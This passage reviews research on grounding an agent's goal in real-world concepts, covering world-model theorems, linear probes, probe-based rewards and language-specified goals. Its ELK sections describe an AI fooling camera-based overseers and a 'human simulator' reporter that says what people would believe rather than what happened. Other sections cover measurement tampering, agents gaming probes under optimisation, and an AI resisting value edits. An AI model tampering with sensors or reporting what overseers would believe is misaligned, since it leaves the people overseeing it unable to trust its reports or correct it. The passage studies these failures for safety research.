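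Richens and colleagues tested the method on a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions, but the average error still fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents learned to handle goals of greater length n.

This is strong evidence that capable agents have world models, but it does little to show which concepts those models contain. The theorem assumes that the agent observes the full state, and the experimenter supplies the list of states. The method recovers how likely one listed state is to follow another. If the states are camera images, the result is a model of camera images. Richens and colleagues leave open what an agent would have to learn about latent variables when it sees only part of its surroundings, as in the diamond laboratory. They also note that the theorem doesn't show that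 the agent uses its model to plan.

### A test with planets

Gravity makes a good direct test because physicists know which concept the model should contain. Kepler could predict the planets' paths from the geometry of ellipses, and Newton explained the ellipses by a force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict orbits and asked whether it had also learned Newton's force law.

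Their network was a transformer, the design behind most language models, with 109 million parameters. It learned from ten million simulated solar systems, which came to 20 billion tokens, the units of text or data that such networks process. Each token stood for a coordinate, rounded to one of 7,000 intervals. The predictions were excellent, with an R² above 0.9999. (R² is the share of the variation that a prediction accounts for, so 1 is perfect.)

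Vafa and colleagues then trained the network further on 100 small artificial datasets to study how it generalised from small amounts of new data. In each dataset, the answer depended only on the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. A network that represents situations in those terms should give similar answers for physically similar situations. This network often gave different answers for similar situations and similar answers for very different ones.

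They also trained the model to output the force. After training on 1 per cent of the true values for our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. For a larger collection of solar systems, they used a program to search for a formula that fit the model's outputs. Five samples gave five different formulas, one of which made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 m₁)). The search found Newton's law every time when applied to a comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities.

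A network trained on the board game Othello appears to have learned roughly as much about the board as it needed to predict the next move, rather than the full board. When researchers trained it to draw the board, it often put pieces in the wrong places, but the wrong board frequently allowed exactly the same legal moves as the real one. A model trained only on images could similarly fail to learn the difference between diamond and cut glass. Networks that generalised more in line with the true board were also better at learning new functions of it, such as which colour has more pieces, and a reward function is likewise a new function of the state of the world.

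In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure to how the orbit network received its data. Each of the 7,000 intervals began as an unrelated random vector, so the network had to learn which intervals were close together, and it did so only partly. The best linear readout of a planet's coordinates had an R² of about 0.86, which is a poor basis for calculating distances.

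Liu and colleagues therefore gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They also varied how many past positions a network could see. They fitted simple linear formulas to each network's internal activity to find out what the network had learned.

| Past positions available | R² for force | R² for the shape of the ellipse |
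|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network fitted an ellipse, as Kepler did, when it was given many past positions, but it computed the force when it was given only the last two. The next position is roughly twice the current one, minus the previous one, plus a term for the force, so a network given those two positions has little left to work out except the force.

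The experiment counters the claim that transformers can't represent force, but it is less encouraging about finding a concept in a model someone else trained. The networks with a longer context predicted more accurately, so an engineer who chose the best predictor would have picked one that represents force less well. Liu and colleagues also simplified the problem. In their data, the force depends only on the planet's position, so every network had the necessary information, and the networks differed in whether they put it in a form that a linear readout could use. A good linear readout is also weaker evidence than the test Vafa and colleagues used, because it doesn't show that the network would rely on force in a new task.

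All these networks were trained only on coordinates or moves. A large language model is also trained on physics textbooks, which gives it another way to learn the concept.

### Whether networks converge

If separately trained networks tend to form the same internal representations, a method for locating the concept of diamond in one model is more likely to work in another. Chan, Lang and Jenner found the evidence mixed. Different image-recognition networks often contain similar circuits and learn to classify examples in a similar order, and researchers can often line up the internal representations of two networks. But a 2014 study of convergence found features that appeared in one network and not in others. Repeated training runs of BERT, an early language model, produced models that generalised differently on later tasks. In a 2023 experiment on problems from group theory, a branch of algebra,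 networks with the same design learned different representations even when they saw the data in the same order.

Wentworth and Lorell are more optimistic. They cite a 2024 study by Huh and colleagues, and engineers' success in grafting and merging networks, as evidence that modern networks largely converge. But engineers often merge models that began as copies of one network, and success in those cases is weaker evidence that networks with separate origins converge.

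Brains show a similar mixture. Flies, pigeons, turtles and macaques all have neurons that respond to lines at particular angles. In some mammals these neurons form pinwheel patterns in the visual cortex, but in others they do not. Convergence seems most likely for features that are useful in nearly every task. It can easily fail for other features, as it did in the planetary networks, where changing only the length of the visible past was enough to change which concept the networks learned.

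### When a richer model covers a person's concepts

An agent's model doesn't have to use a person's concepts if it has features from which those concepts can be built. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, make this precise. They describe a person's ontology as a function λ that takes a complete course of events, ξ, and returns the strength of each feature ω that the person cares about. The value of what happened is a weighted sum:

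G(ξ) = Σ λ(ξ, ω) R(ω), summed over all features.

R(ω) is how much the person likes the feature. For the box, the features could be grams of diamond, worth 1 point each, and grams of glass, worth −0.1 points each.

People give feedback based on what they believe happened, so Lang and Forré add a second function for the strength of each feature that a person infers from an observation. Suppose the agent puts a picture of 40 grams of diamond in front of the camera, and the person believes the diamond is real and awards 40 points. A naive learner would assign 40 points to putting up pictures. If the learner accounts for the person's belief, it would instead assign one point per gram of diamond, and therefore zero points to the picture plan, which produces no diamond.

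This works only if the person's beliefs vary enough. Suppose every box they judged seemed to hold equal amounts of diamond and glass, and a box with 10 grams of each earned 9 points. Weights of 1 point per gram of diamond and −0.1 per gram of glass fit that score, but so do weights of 0.5 and 0.4. The two pairs give different scores to 10 grams of pure glass, −1 and 4. Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears when the believed feature strengths span every combination that can actually occur.

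In practice nobody can list all of a person's features, so Lang and Forré ask when a richer set can replace them. A richer model covers the person's if it can reproduce every pattern of values and feedback that the person's features allow. This holds if each of the person's features is a fixed weighted sum of the richer ones, both for what happened and for what the person believes happened. For example, a model might have separate features for diamond made of carbon-12 and diamond made of carbon-13. The person's "diamond" is the sum of the two, so the model covers it even if the person has never heard of isotopes. If the beliefs also vary enough in the richer model, a learner can use that model in place of the person's and still recover the right values.

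In what they call a preliminary proposal, Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from a large pretrained network, possibly with sparse autoencoders, which split the network's internal activity into many features that people can often interpret. The requirement of a weighted sum is demanding. A model that tracked only a planet's distance r would contain enough information to work out how the force varies, but it would not cover a person who cared about force, because no multiple of r equals 1/r². The person's features must also be facts about what really happened. Diamond meets this condition, but phlogiston does not exist, so a chemist who wanted it would have to revise the request before anyone could look for it in a network.

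## Finding the concept from labelled examples

Even if a model has features that together represent "diamond", someone still has to find the right combination. An engineer can try to find it from examples, without having to guess in advance how the model represents diamond. A mineralogist labels a few hundred situations as diamond or no diamond, a program looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity that matches the labels, and that pattern becomes the reward function.

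### Fitting a probe

The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that reads a concept from a network's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing an input. Write h(s) for the list of activations when the model is in state s. A linear probe computes a weighted sum,

f(s) = w · h(s) + b = w₁h₁(s) + w₂h₂(s) + … + b,

and classes the state as diamond when f(s) is above zero. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) chooses the weights by a method simple enough to do by hand. Average the activations over all the cases with the label "yes" to get μ⁺, and over all those with the label "no" to get μ⁻. Then

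w = μ⁺ − μ⁻ and b = −½ w · (μ⁺ + μ⁻).

The weights point from the average "no" example to the average "yes" example, and b puts the dividing line halfway between them. In the paper, each concept had 5,000 examples of each kind, and each example was a list of 2,304 activations.

An example with two activations shows the main difficulty. Suppose h₁ is 1 when there is diamond in the box and 0 otherwise, and h₂ is 2 when the camera image looks like diamond and 0 otherwise. The engineer sees the numbers but doesn't know what either stands for. The mineralogist labels 50 boxes with diamond in plain view and 50 empty ones. The mean activations are μ⁺ = (1, 2) and μ⁻ = (0, 0), so the probe is f = h₁ + 2h₂ − 2.5.

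| Situation | h₁, h₂ | f | Probe's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in plain view | 1, 2 | 2.5 | Diamond |
| Empty box | 0, 0 | −2.5 | No diamond |
| Empty box, picture in front of the lens | 0, 2 | 1.5 | Diamond |
| Diamond under a closed lid | 1, 0 | −1.5 | No diamond |

The probe fits all 100 labels but gets both new situations wrong. A probe that read only h₁, or only h₂, would also fit every label, so the labels cannot distinguish "diamond in the box" from "looks like diamond to the labeller". Another thousand labels of the same two kinds would not help. An agent with this probe as its reward function would again prefer to put up the picture.

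More varied labels would help if they were correct. If all four situations appear equally often and a mineralogist opens the box each time to label them, then μ⁺ = (1, 1) and μ⁻ = (0, 1), which gives the correct weights, (1, 0). But if the mineralogist labels the same situations from the camera image, the picture gets a "yes" and the closed box a "no". The weights are then (0, 2), so the probe detects only the appearance of diamond.

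Something similar can happen with language models. Researchers often train a probe for correct answers by pairing each true answer with an invented false one. *Inside-Out* (2025) points out that a model tends to assign invented answers low probability, so the probe may learn to detect that probability instead of correctness. The paper chose its training questions to reduce this risk but did not test how serious it was.

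Leaving out the labels doesn't remove the ambiguity either. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) describes an earlier method, contrast-consistent search, which adds "true" and "false" to each statement in turn and looks for a direction in the activations along which the two versions get opposite values. Both truth and "what the labeller would believe" have this property.

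### Learning a concept from a user's answers

Labelling also takes people time, especially when the concept is rare. *Towards customizable reinforcement learning agents* (Soni, Thakur and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem in a two-dimensional version of Minecraft. The agent has to deliver a ladder. It can make one from a plank or repair a broken one from a storage area, but the user doesn't want it to enter the storage area. The agent works with images and has no concept of "in the storage area", so the paper's system, PRESCA, shows the user various states to label by whether the concept applies.

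If 2 per cent of states were in the storage area, finding 50 positive examples by random sampling would take about 2,500 questions. PRESCA needs fewer because it also uses the fact that the agent must be in the storage area to pick up a broken ladder. It finds moments when the agent has just picked one up, and queries the user about the state before and about states a few moves away. It trains a classifier on the answers, uses the classifier to train the agent to avoid the storage area, and saves the concept for future users. Soni and colleagues report that this effectively aligned the agent with the user's preference.

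The method could supply some of the labels missing from the diamond example. If the arm lifts a stone out of the box and a laboratory test confirms that it is diamond, then there was diamond in the box just before the arm removed it, even if the camera couldn't see it. This hardly mattered in the Minecraft experiment, because the user can correctly judge the agent's location from the image.

### The guarded diamond

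*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) considers an AI whose plans are too complicated for people to judge. The problem it poses, usually called ELK, is how to train a model to report the information it has about events that its sensors don't show. In the paper's example, an AI controls the machinery of a vault containing a diamond. A learned predictor takes the video so far and a sequence of actions, and predicts the video that would follow. People judge the predicted videos, and the AI searches for actions that lead to good ones. Some of those actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera.

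Suppose a thief will put a screen in front of the camera, and the predictor correctly forecasts that the video will keep showing a diamond. Its calculations must somehow reflect the screen. Christiano and colleagues would therefore add a second output to the network, called a reporter, which uses the predictor's calculations to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the vault. People would train the reporter on situations simple enough that they were sure of the answers, and hope it also answered correctly in harder ones.

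At least two kinds of reporter would do equally well in this training:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human concepts. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
- The human simulator takes only the actions and the video, including the predicted part, and works out what a person who saw them would conclude.

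In the two-activation example, the translator corresponds to reading h₁ and the simulator to reading h₂. They agree whenever people can tell what happened, and the training cases are chosen so that people always can. When the AI finds a way to fool people, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe. If the labels contain mistakes, the simulator fits them better than the translator does, because it reproduces the mistakes.

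Adding more cameras would make tampering harder, but Christiano and colleagues didn't want safety to depend on having more sensors than the AI could fool. They also wanted a method that would work however the predictor represented the world. They therefore rejected a training strategy as soon as they could describe one plausible case in which it failed. A strategy rejected this way might still work in practice.

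### Two strategies and their counterexamples

The first strategy is to get better labels from someone who knows more than the camera shows. An operator runs the vault, tries to fool observers, and then labels what really happened. Suppose a person could use any of 100 software flaws to tamper with the camera. The operator uses flaw 9, while an observer checks flaws 12, 17 and 90 and sees nothing wrong. A reporter that simulates this observer gives the wrong answer, so training would penalise it.

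But training would not penalise a reporter that simulates a more careful observer who checks all 100 flaws. This reporter fails only when the AI uses something no person knows about, such as an effect in transistors that corrupts the camera's memory under conditions that look harmless. Other AI systems could teach more physics to the people who label the cases before the labelling starts, and the reporter would then have to simulate better-informed people. The predictor might still know something that people and their assistants could discover only with far more computation than it took to train the predictor.

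The second strategy keeps the same labels but penalises complicated reporters. A human simulator must contain a model of how people reason about everything in the vault, whereas a translator needs only a kind of dictionary. If the model of human reasoning takes 10 million bits to describe and the dictionary takes 1 million, the penalty favours the translator.

However, the dictionary gets longer as the predictor becomes more detailed. Translating from solid objects to "diamond in the vault" is easy, but translating from molecules takes more steps, and from quantum fields more still. Once the dictionary takes 20 million bits, the same penalty favours the simulator, whose size depends only on the people it simulates. A reporter that answers only one question needs a shorter dictionary, but that dictionary can still become longer than the simulator.

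A variation penalises reporters for using what the predictor computes last. The human simulator seems to need the predicted video, which is computed last, while the translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed where the diamond is. Christiano and colleagues give a counterexample in which a thief first makes the camera permanently show a safe diamond and will steal the real one only if nobody can find out. Once the predictor represents the tampering, a reporter can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, but not yet whether the thief will take it. The human simulator, which predicts people's beliefs, can therefore answer earlier than the honest translator.

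The Alignment Research Center, which published the ELK report, later held a prize competition for new strategies. Its *ELK prize results* describes an honourable mention that uses pairs of worlds with identical video, where the diamond is safe in one and stolen in the other. The human simulator must give the same answer in both, so the strategy rewards reporters whose answers depend on what is really happening. That excludes a pure simulator, but a reporter could also earn the reward by answering differently for the wrong reason, such as the colour of the thief's gloves.

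### Where the problem stands

Christiano and colleagues hoped to make significant progress on the problem by the end of 2022, but it was still open in June 2026. That month, *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proved a limit on what feedback can achieve. The paper defines an honest answer as the one that the agent considers most probable, and a truthful answer as one that is correct. A capable enough agent with enough information is honest exactly when it is truthful, so one might reward correct answers and expect honesty to follow.

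They prove two results about this approach. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training and the agent can learn the pattern behind them, then every agent that reliably maximises the training reward will give the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. This happened to the probe that learned from camera images. The second result covers an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some in other situations. Training may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator if the method doesn't favour one agent over another that performs equally well.

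For example, an engineer labels short programs as correct or faulty and gets every label right. A model trained on these labels could learn to find faults in general, or only the faults this engineer would notice. The difference appears only on programs with faults too subtle for the engineer.

The second theorem rules out certainty but does not establish how often training goes wrong. It also does not rule out methods that look inside the agent instead of judging only its behaviour. Friedl and colleagues assume in their proof that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so they do not address the problem of finding the concept of diamond in an unfamiliar model. Even an agent that has a variable for exactly what people mean by diamond might not report that variable's value honestly.

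Current work includes Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, which aims to distinguish predictions in which the diamond really stays in the vault from predictions in which someone makes it appear to stay. It treats tampering as an anomaly in how the model reaches its prediction. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) varies the quality of oversight during training and tells a language model how good the oversight of its answers is. After training, people ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. This depends on the model extending the pattern beyond the best evaluator used in training, which the training data alone cannot guarantee.

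Researchers can also test detectors on cases where the truth is known. Roger, Greenblatt and others published benchmarks for measurement tampering in 2023. In these tests, several measurements all indicate that something has happened, and the detector has to work out whether it did or whether something interfered with the measurements. The benchmarks are useful, but they include only tampering that their designers understand, and the vault is dangerous because of the kinds that nobody understands.

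### What a perfect method would imply

*Implications of automated ontology identification* supposes that someone has an automatic method for extending a concept from labelled cases, and asks what else would follow. The labels come from an "easy set" of situations that people can judge perfectly. The method uses them to produce a reporter that is guaranteed never to answer "yes" when the truth is "no", although it may answer "no" when the truth is "yes". The reporter is also guaranteed to answer "yes" correctly in at least one case outside the easy set.

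Since every new "yes" is certain to be correct, people can add those cases to the training set and run the method again, and each round adds at least one more case. If a suitable predictor always exists for the next round, the process can stop only when it has answered every case correctly. A few labels about diamonds in plain view would then determine the answer for every strange situation in which the question has one.

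According to the essay, this is unbelievable because extending a concept to unfamiliar situations depends on what people care about. If surgery turned a dog into its exact mirror image, the dog would look healthy but starve, because the molecules of life come in left- and right-handed forms and its body could no longer use any food on Earth. A labeller who had never heard of this would have no reason to include such a case. A mirror-image diamond, however, is still a diamond. The labels don't explain why reflection matters for a dog but not for a diamond, so it is hard to see how a method could get both right.

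The essay is presented as early-stage work and does not claim a formal proof of impossibility. Readers found several weak points. One is that the guaranteed extra case may be trivial. If the task is to recognise essays about astrology, a program could learn in each round to handle essays with one more blank space at the end, and improve forever without learning anything more about astrology. The argument also depends mostly on the guarantee of certainty. If each round were only 99 per cent likely to be free of mistakes, and the rounds were independent, the chance of no mistakes after 100 rounds would be about 37 per cent.

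Another reader replied that borderline cases need no answer. If a machine takes a diamond apart atom by atom and then rebuilds it, there may be no fact about whether the same diamond is still in the vault. A reporter can label such cases ambiguous, as long as it gets the easy cases right and some of the difficult but unambiguous ones. The AI is looking for a plan that keeps the diamond safe, so it can choose one that clearly does.

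The essay anticipated part of this reply, arguing that a reporter must already understand people's values to know when to stop extending a concept. The dog example is meant to show why. The labeller would see a clear case of a healthy dog, so a reporter might well answer "yes" when it should decline to answer.

For a goal like diamond, the reply is convincing. The mineralogist's count of carbon atoms with four carbon neighbours is the same for a stone and its mirror image, so a definition settles that case without appealing to values. Plans with doubtful outcomes can be rejected, though this also rules out some good ones. The essay's argument still largely holds for a concept like health, which has no such definition. For both kinds of concept, the reporter still has to get some difficult but unambiguous cases right, which are the cases ELK addresses.

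### How well probes hold up

Recent experiments have tested probes on cases that differ from the training cases. Most concern truth in language models, since researchers can easily collect true and false statements. Researchers often measure success by AUROC, the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect probe has an AUROC of 1, guessing gives 0.5, and a probe that always scores false statements above true ones has an AUROC of 0.

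*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes at each layer of a model on simple factual statements. From the fourth layer on, the probes were nearly perfect on statements of the same kind. But on negated versions of the statements, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC of about 0, meaning they systematically classed true statements as false and false ones as true. Probes trained the same way on the middle layers handled negation well. An engineer who tested the probes only on the original kind of statement would have had no reason to prefer the middle layers.

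A probe for one kind of truth may also fail on another. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) found that in Llama-3.3-70B, probes for five kinds of truth worked well on one another's statements, but a probe trained on a form of lying with inverted expectations scored about 0.28 on them, well below chance. A probe trained on all the kinds together did well on each, so a shared direction existed even though probes trained on some of the narrower sets missed it.

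*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) drew a more pessimistic conclusion. It compared the weights of probes trained on different tasks and found that most pairs had a cosine similarity below 0.5, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. Probes transferred only between tasks whose directions were similar. But a similarity just under 0.5 is an angle only slightly over 60 degrees, and a single direction could still work for every task even if each task's probe found a different one.

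When a probe fails, the activations usually still contain the information it was trained to find. *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness* (2026) found that probes lost accuracy on new kinds of task, especially with long answers, yet a fresh probe trained on the new task could still do well. The relation between the activations and correctness had changed. Retraining can therefore help when someone can collect new labels, but not with plans whose results nobody can check. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, from November 2026, still describes transfer between datasets as difficult. It also cites evidence that typing errors and rewording can disrupt a probe, and that training on varied datasets helps.

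Truth is unusually abstract, so a physical quantity might be easier to read. Filling a box also requires an amount in grams rather than a yes or no. *Near-Zero Forgetting Is Not Enough* (2026) used linear probes of this kind to read the positions of an object and a robot's wrist from the activations of robot-control models. It scored the probes by R², which is 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average. R² could become very negative when a probe had to extrapolate beyond its training cases, so the researchers recorded anything below −1 as −1. An R² of −1 means the squared errors total twice those from guessing the average.

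An agent that maximises diamond will need the probe to extrapolate beyond the labelled examples. If the labelled boxes held up to 40 grams, the agent will look for plans that the probe scores at 400 grams, and nobody has tested the probe in that range.

### Probe readings as rewards

Researchers have nevertheless begun to train language models on rewards from probes. In the most detailed of these experiments, *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce hallucinations (false claims stated as fact) in Gemma-3-12B-IT, a model with 12 billion parameters. They used a dataset of about 20,000 questions that call for long answers. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked out the factual claims in Gemma's answers, checked them by web search and labelled each one. They then trained a probe to predict these labels from Gemma's activations, and it reached an AUROC of 0.94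 on held-out examples.

When the probe flags a claim, the system asks the model to keep, retract or correct it. Two further probes score the retractions and corrections, and these scores supply the main part of the reward. The other parts, which Gemma judges itself, are whether the text is readable and on topic. After 360 training steps, the complete system produced 58 per cent fewer hallucinations than the original model:

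| Source of the improvement | Percentage points |
|---|---|
| The trained model makes fewer false claims in the first place | 10 |
| Corrections placed in the text make the rest of the answer more careful | 35 |
| Corrections and retractions deal with the flagged claims themselves | 13 |

These figures include using the probes to choose the best of 32 attempts at each correction. Only the first row gives the change in what the trained model does unaided. The trained model made 63.4 factual claims per answer, compared with 63.6 before, so this change didn't come from saying less. Its results on standard benchmarks barely changed.

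Computing the probes' rewards for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818, while having Gemini check everything by web search would have cost an estimated $344,064. When Prasad and colleagues used Gemma's own grades to choose the best of 256 attempts at each correction, the success rate was nearly 15 percentage points lower than when they used the probes. Gemma's activations evidently contained information about the quality of the corrections that its grades didn't reflect.

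The detector was less reliable in use than the figure of 0.94 suggests. When it monitored the trained model's corrected answers, it caught 56 per cent of the false claims, and 85 per cent of the claims it flagged were false. Gemini supplied both the labels for the probes and the final evaluation, so the probes would have learned any error Gemini made regularly, and the evaluation would have missed it. Prasad and colleagues checked many labels by hand, which reduces this worry but doesn't remove it.

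Strong optimisation against a detector can stop it tracking its concept, so a model in training might also learn to score well on the probe without doing what the probe is supposed to measure. Prasad and colleagues computed the rewards from a frozen copy of the original model, so the trained model could not raise its reward by changing the activations that the probe read. Their results suggest that this was enough to prevent the problem in their experiment, but they say that it might not be enough under further optimisation.

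*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives an idea of what a probe needs to be useful as a reward. It trained linear probes on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to judge answers to science questions. On macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that gives each class equal weight and has a maximum of 1, the probes scored 0.767 with 50 training questions, 0.805 with 100, and 0.834 with 1,000. Most of the benefit came from the first hundred questions. More complicated probes did hardly any better.

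*Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026), which used probe rewards to train a model that writes practice tasks, notes that a probe that classifies test examples well can still give nearly the same reward to everything the model currently produces. The model then has almost nothing to learn from. A diamond probe with only a yes-or-no output would have this problem once the box held one diamond, because adding a second would not change the reward.

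### Attaching motivation to a concept

Byrnes, who had questioned whether an agent would keep using the labelled parts of its model, described a more direct use of labelled examples in 2023. It is meant for a future AI that learns as the brain does. One part of this AI produces thoughts, including plans, and another part, the value function, rates how appealing each thought is. Byrnes suggests letting the AI learn about the world first, then finding the activations for a chosen concept and editing the value function to give that concept a very high value. Everything else could start at zero.

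Byrnes compares this to a person who hears someone they greatly admire say that the moon is wonderful. From then on, anything to do with the moon appeals to the listener, and the thought of someone destroying it upsets them. For the AI, Byrnes chose the concept of human flourishing. To find it, people could play videos to the AI and record which of its activations appear when somebody says "human flourishing".

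This has the same ambiguity as the diamond labels. The activations might stand for human flourishing, a person saying those words, or a person saying them in a video. Byrnes grants this and, before using the candidate, would study it further by checking when it is active and what it connects to. He also thinks a concept about the outside world is easier to find than "I am being helpful". To label examples of being helpful, people would have to catch the AI being sincerely helpful, and they can't tell from its actions whether it is sincere.

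If the value of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the values of its parts, as in Byrnes's simple model, the agent may also value thoughts about mere pictures of diamonds. Suppose "diamond" has a value of 10 and everything else has a value of 0. If diamond makes up half of the thought "diamond in the box" and half of "a picture of a diamond in front of the lens", both thoughts are worth 5. Byrnes gives a similar example, in which someone who newly admires the moon would also be drawn to moon-themed trading cards. An agent that judges plans by its present values has no reason to deceive itself about what is in the box, but it may like the picture for its own sake.

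Byrnes called the plan mediocre and listed other ways it could fail. People would have to make the change after the AI had learned the concept but before it could resist them. An AI that cared only about the concept might not charge its batteries, so it would probably also have to learn to value useful habits. It might then come to prefer those habits to the original goal. Byrnes could not predict what such an AI would do, but thought the result could plausibly be good.

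Byrnes had become more worried by the end of 2025. In *My AGI safety research*, his review of that year, he describes this as one of his two general ideas for aligning a brain-like AI. The other is to give it something like human social instincts. He thinks both have severe problems that may have no solution, but he has no better idea. His main worry about the first is that people would choose the AI's desires at one moment, while the AI would go on learning, meeting new situations and revising its concepts. He wrote two essays on this problem in 2025, was still confused about it afterwards, and made it one of his two immediate tasks for 2026.

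## Stating the goal in language

Collecting labels for every new concept takes effort, but models trained on the enormous number of images and videos that people have already captioned have learned which words go with which scenes. A user might therefore write "fill the box with diamond" and let such a model connect the words to states. Some systems compare the sentence with the whole predicted scene. Others first break the scene into objects and properties, or translate the sentence into a formal task description.

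### Comparing the sentence with a predicted scene

Many recent robot planners use a photograph of the desired result as their goal. They predict what the camera would show after each possible plan, and choose the plan whose prediction is closest to the photograph in latent space, the model's internal numerical representation of images. But somebody has to produce the photograph before the robot has done the job.

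Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded World Model*, replaced the photograph with a sentence. They started from an embedding model, a network that turns both videos and texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings. Its developers trained it to find videos from text, so a video and a good description of it get similar embeddings. The planner then works like this:

1. It proposes several movements of the robot arm without reading the instruction.
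2. For each movement, a program draws the arm's future positions on a black background and adds these frames to the current camera image.
3. A predictor network uses the frames to predict how the embedding model would represent the video that the camera would record.
4. The last part of the embedding model turns this prediction into an embedding v. It also turns the instruction, together with the current image, into an embedding g.
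5. The robot carries out the movement with the highest score, v · g.

Both embeddings have length 1, so the score is their cosine similarity. Only the predictor learns from robot data, and that data needs no captions.

The main test, WISER, uses a simulated table with four coloured cubes and three printed images. Each instruction identifies, often indirectly, a cube and an image to put it on, and the planner chooses among 12 movements. The planner succeeded on 87 per cent of 288 tasks with new images and wording. Ten vision-language-action models, which go directly from image and instruction to movement, averaged 22 per cent after training on the same demonstrations, and the best reached 47 per cent. Random choice would succeed about 8 per cent of the time.

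When the planner scored the true future video instead of a prediction, it reached 93 per cent, so prediction errors reduced its performance only slightly. The choice of embedding model mattered far more. With true future video, a smaller model from the same family reached 33 per cent, and a different model, Perception Encoder, reached zero.

In a more realistic simulation, with instructions such as "pick up the fruit", the new planner succeeded in all 70 trials. A system that used a large Google model to identify the objects succeeded in 66, and a planner that worked from goal photographs succeeded in 25. On a real robot arm, the new planner completed 55 of 60 tasks and the system with the Google model completed 52.

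An earlier system, GenRL (2024), also joined a video-language embedding to a world model, but it needed a learned adapter between the two. LAGO, the system in *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026), instead turns the sentence into predicted states and measures the distance to them. Its network predicts the next latent state when given an action. The same network can also take a sentence and a number between 0 and 1, and predict the latent state that fraction of the way to the goal. It learned this second task from 10,000 demonstrations with written descriptions.

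The planner asks for K subgoals, g₁ to g_K, usually five. It then simulates a sequence of actions, which gives the states z₁ to z_H, and computes

cost = Σ λᵏ mₖ, where mₖ = −τ log Σ exp(−d(z_h, gₖ)/τ).

The outer sum runs over the subgoals and the inner sum over the simulated steps. The distance d is the mean squared difference between two latent states. With a small τ, mₖ is close to the smallest distance between the plan and subgoal k. For example, if the plan's simulated states are at distances 0.5, 0.1 and 0.3 from subgoal k, mₖ is about 0.1, so the plan only has to come near each subgoal at some point. A λ below 1 gives the early subgoals more weight. The planner predicts the subgoals again at every step.

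Barbeau and colleagues tested LAGO on Kingdom, a grid world with goals such as "reach the left of the dragon" and water that ends the episode. At a distance of six steps, LAGO succeeded 97 per cent of the time. A planner that worked from an image of the goal succeeded 78 per cent of the time, and a network that learned to copy the demonstrators' actions 56 per cent. Among systems that score images directly by how well they match the sentence, the best reached 52.6 per cent, even though it was given the true outcome of every plan while LAGO had to predict outcomes. On a simulated robot task with a drawer, a window and a cube, LAGO's lead over that system was smaller, at 55.3 per cent against 48.8.

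LAGO did much worse over long distances. At 18 steps in Kingdom it succeeded 8 per cent of the time, compared with 39 per cent when the researchers supplied subgoals from the true shortest path. Much of the difficulty was therefore in identifying the right states from the sentence.

### Comparing objects and their properties

A single similarity score mixes everything in the scene together. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Prediction with Factorized World States*, separate the parts first. Their system, StateFactory, is for agents that receive written descriptions of their surroundings. After each action, a language model updates a list of objects. Each object has an identity, such as "mug", and attributes with values, such as "location: on the table". The language model also turns the goal into a list of this kind. For each object k in the goal, the system then looks for the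 best match in the scene:

rₖ = max over objects i of [ sim(identity of k, identity of i) × average sim(wanted value, actual value) ].

Here sim is the similarity between two pieces of text, computed with a small embedding model, and the average runs over the attributes mentioned in the goal. The reward is the average of rₖ over the objects in the goal.

Suppose the goal is a stone with "material: diamond" and "location: in the box". The scene has a glass stone in the box and a diamond on the shelf. If "glass" has a similarity of 0.6 to "diamond", the glass stone scores (0.6 + 1)/2 = 0.8. If "on the shelf" has a similarity of 0.4 to "in the box", the diamond scores (1 + 0.4)/2 = 0.7. The reward is the higher score, 0.8, and it rises to 1 when the agent puts the diamond in the box. A second diamond in the box would not raise the reward, because the formula uses only the best match. A goal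 of filling the box would have to list an amount as one of its attributes.

Shen and colleagues tested the rewards on 2,454 recorded episodes from five text environments, including household chores, science experiments and online shopping. They measured error with the EPIC distance, √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between predicted and true rewards. The distance is 0 when the two are perfectly correlated and about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated.

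| Source of the reward | Average EPIC distance |
|---|---|
| Model trained on all five environments | 0.282 |
| StateFactory, with no training on them | 0.297 |
| Language model asked to rate progress | 0.322 |
| Models trained on one environment each | 0.476 to 0.597 |
| VLWM-critic, a reward model trained on other data | 0.738 |

Splitting objects into attributes helped, reducing the distance to 0.30, from 0.35 with a list of whole objects and 0.57 with raw descriptions. But the method was only modestly better than simply asking a language model, which worked better in two of the five environments. When an agent used StateFactory to rank its actions, its success rate rose from 34 to 56 per cent on household chores and from 23 to 35 per cent on science experiments.

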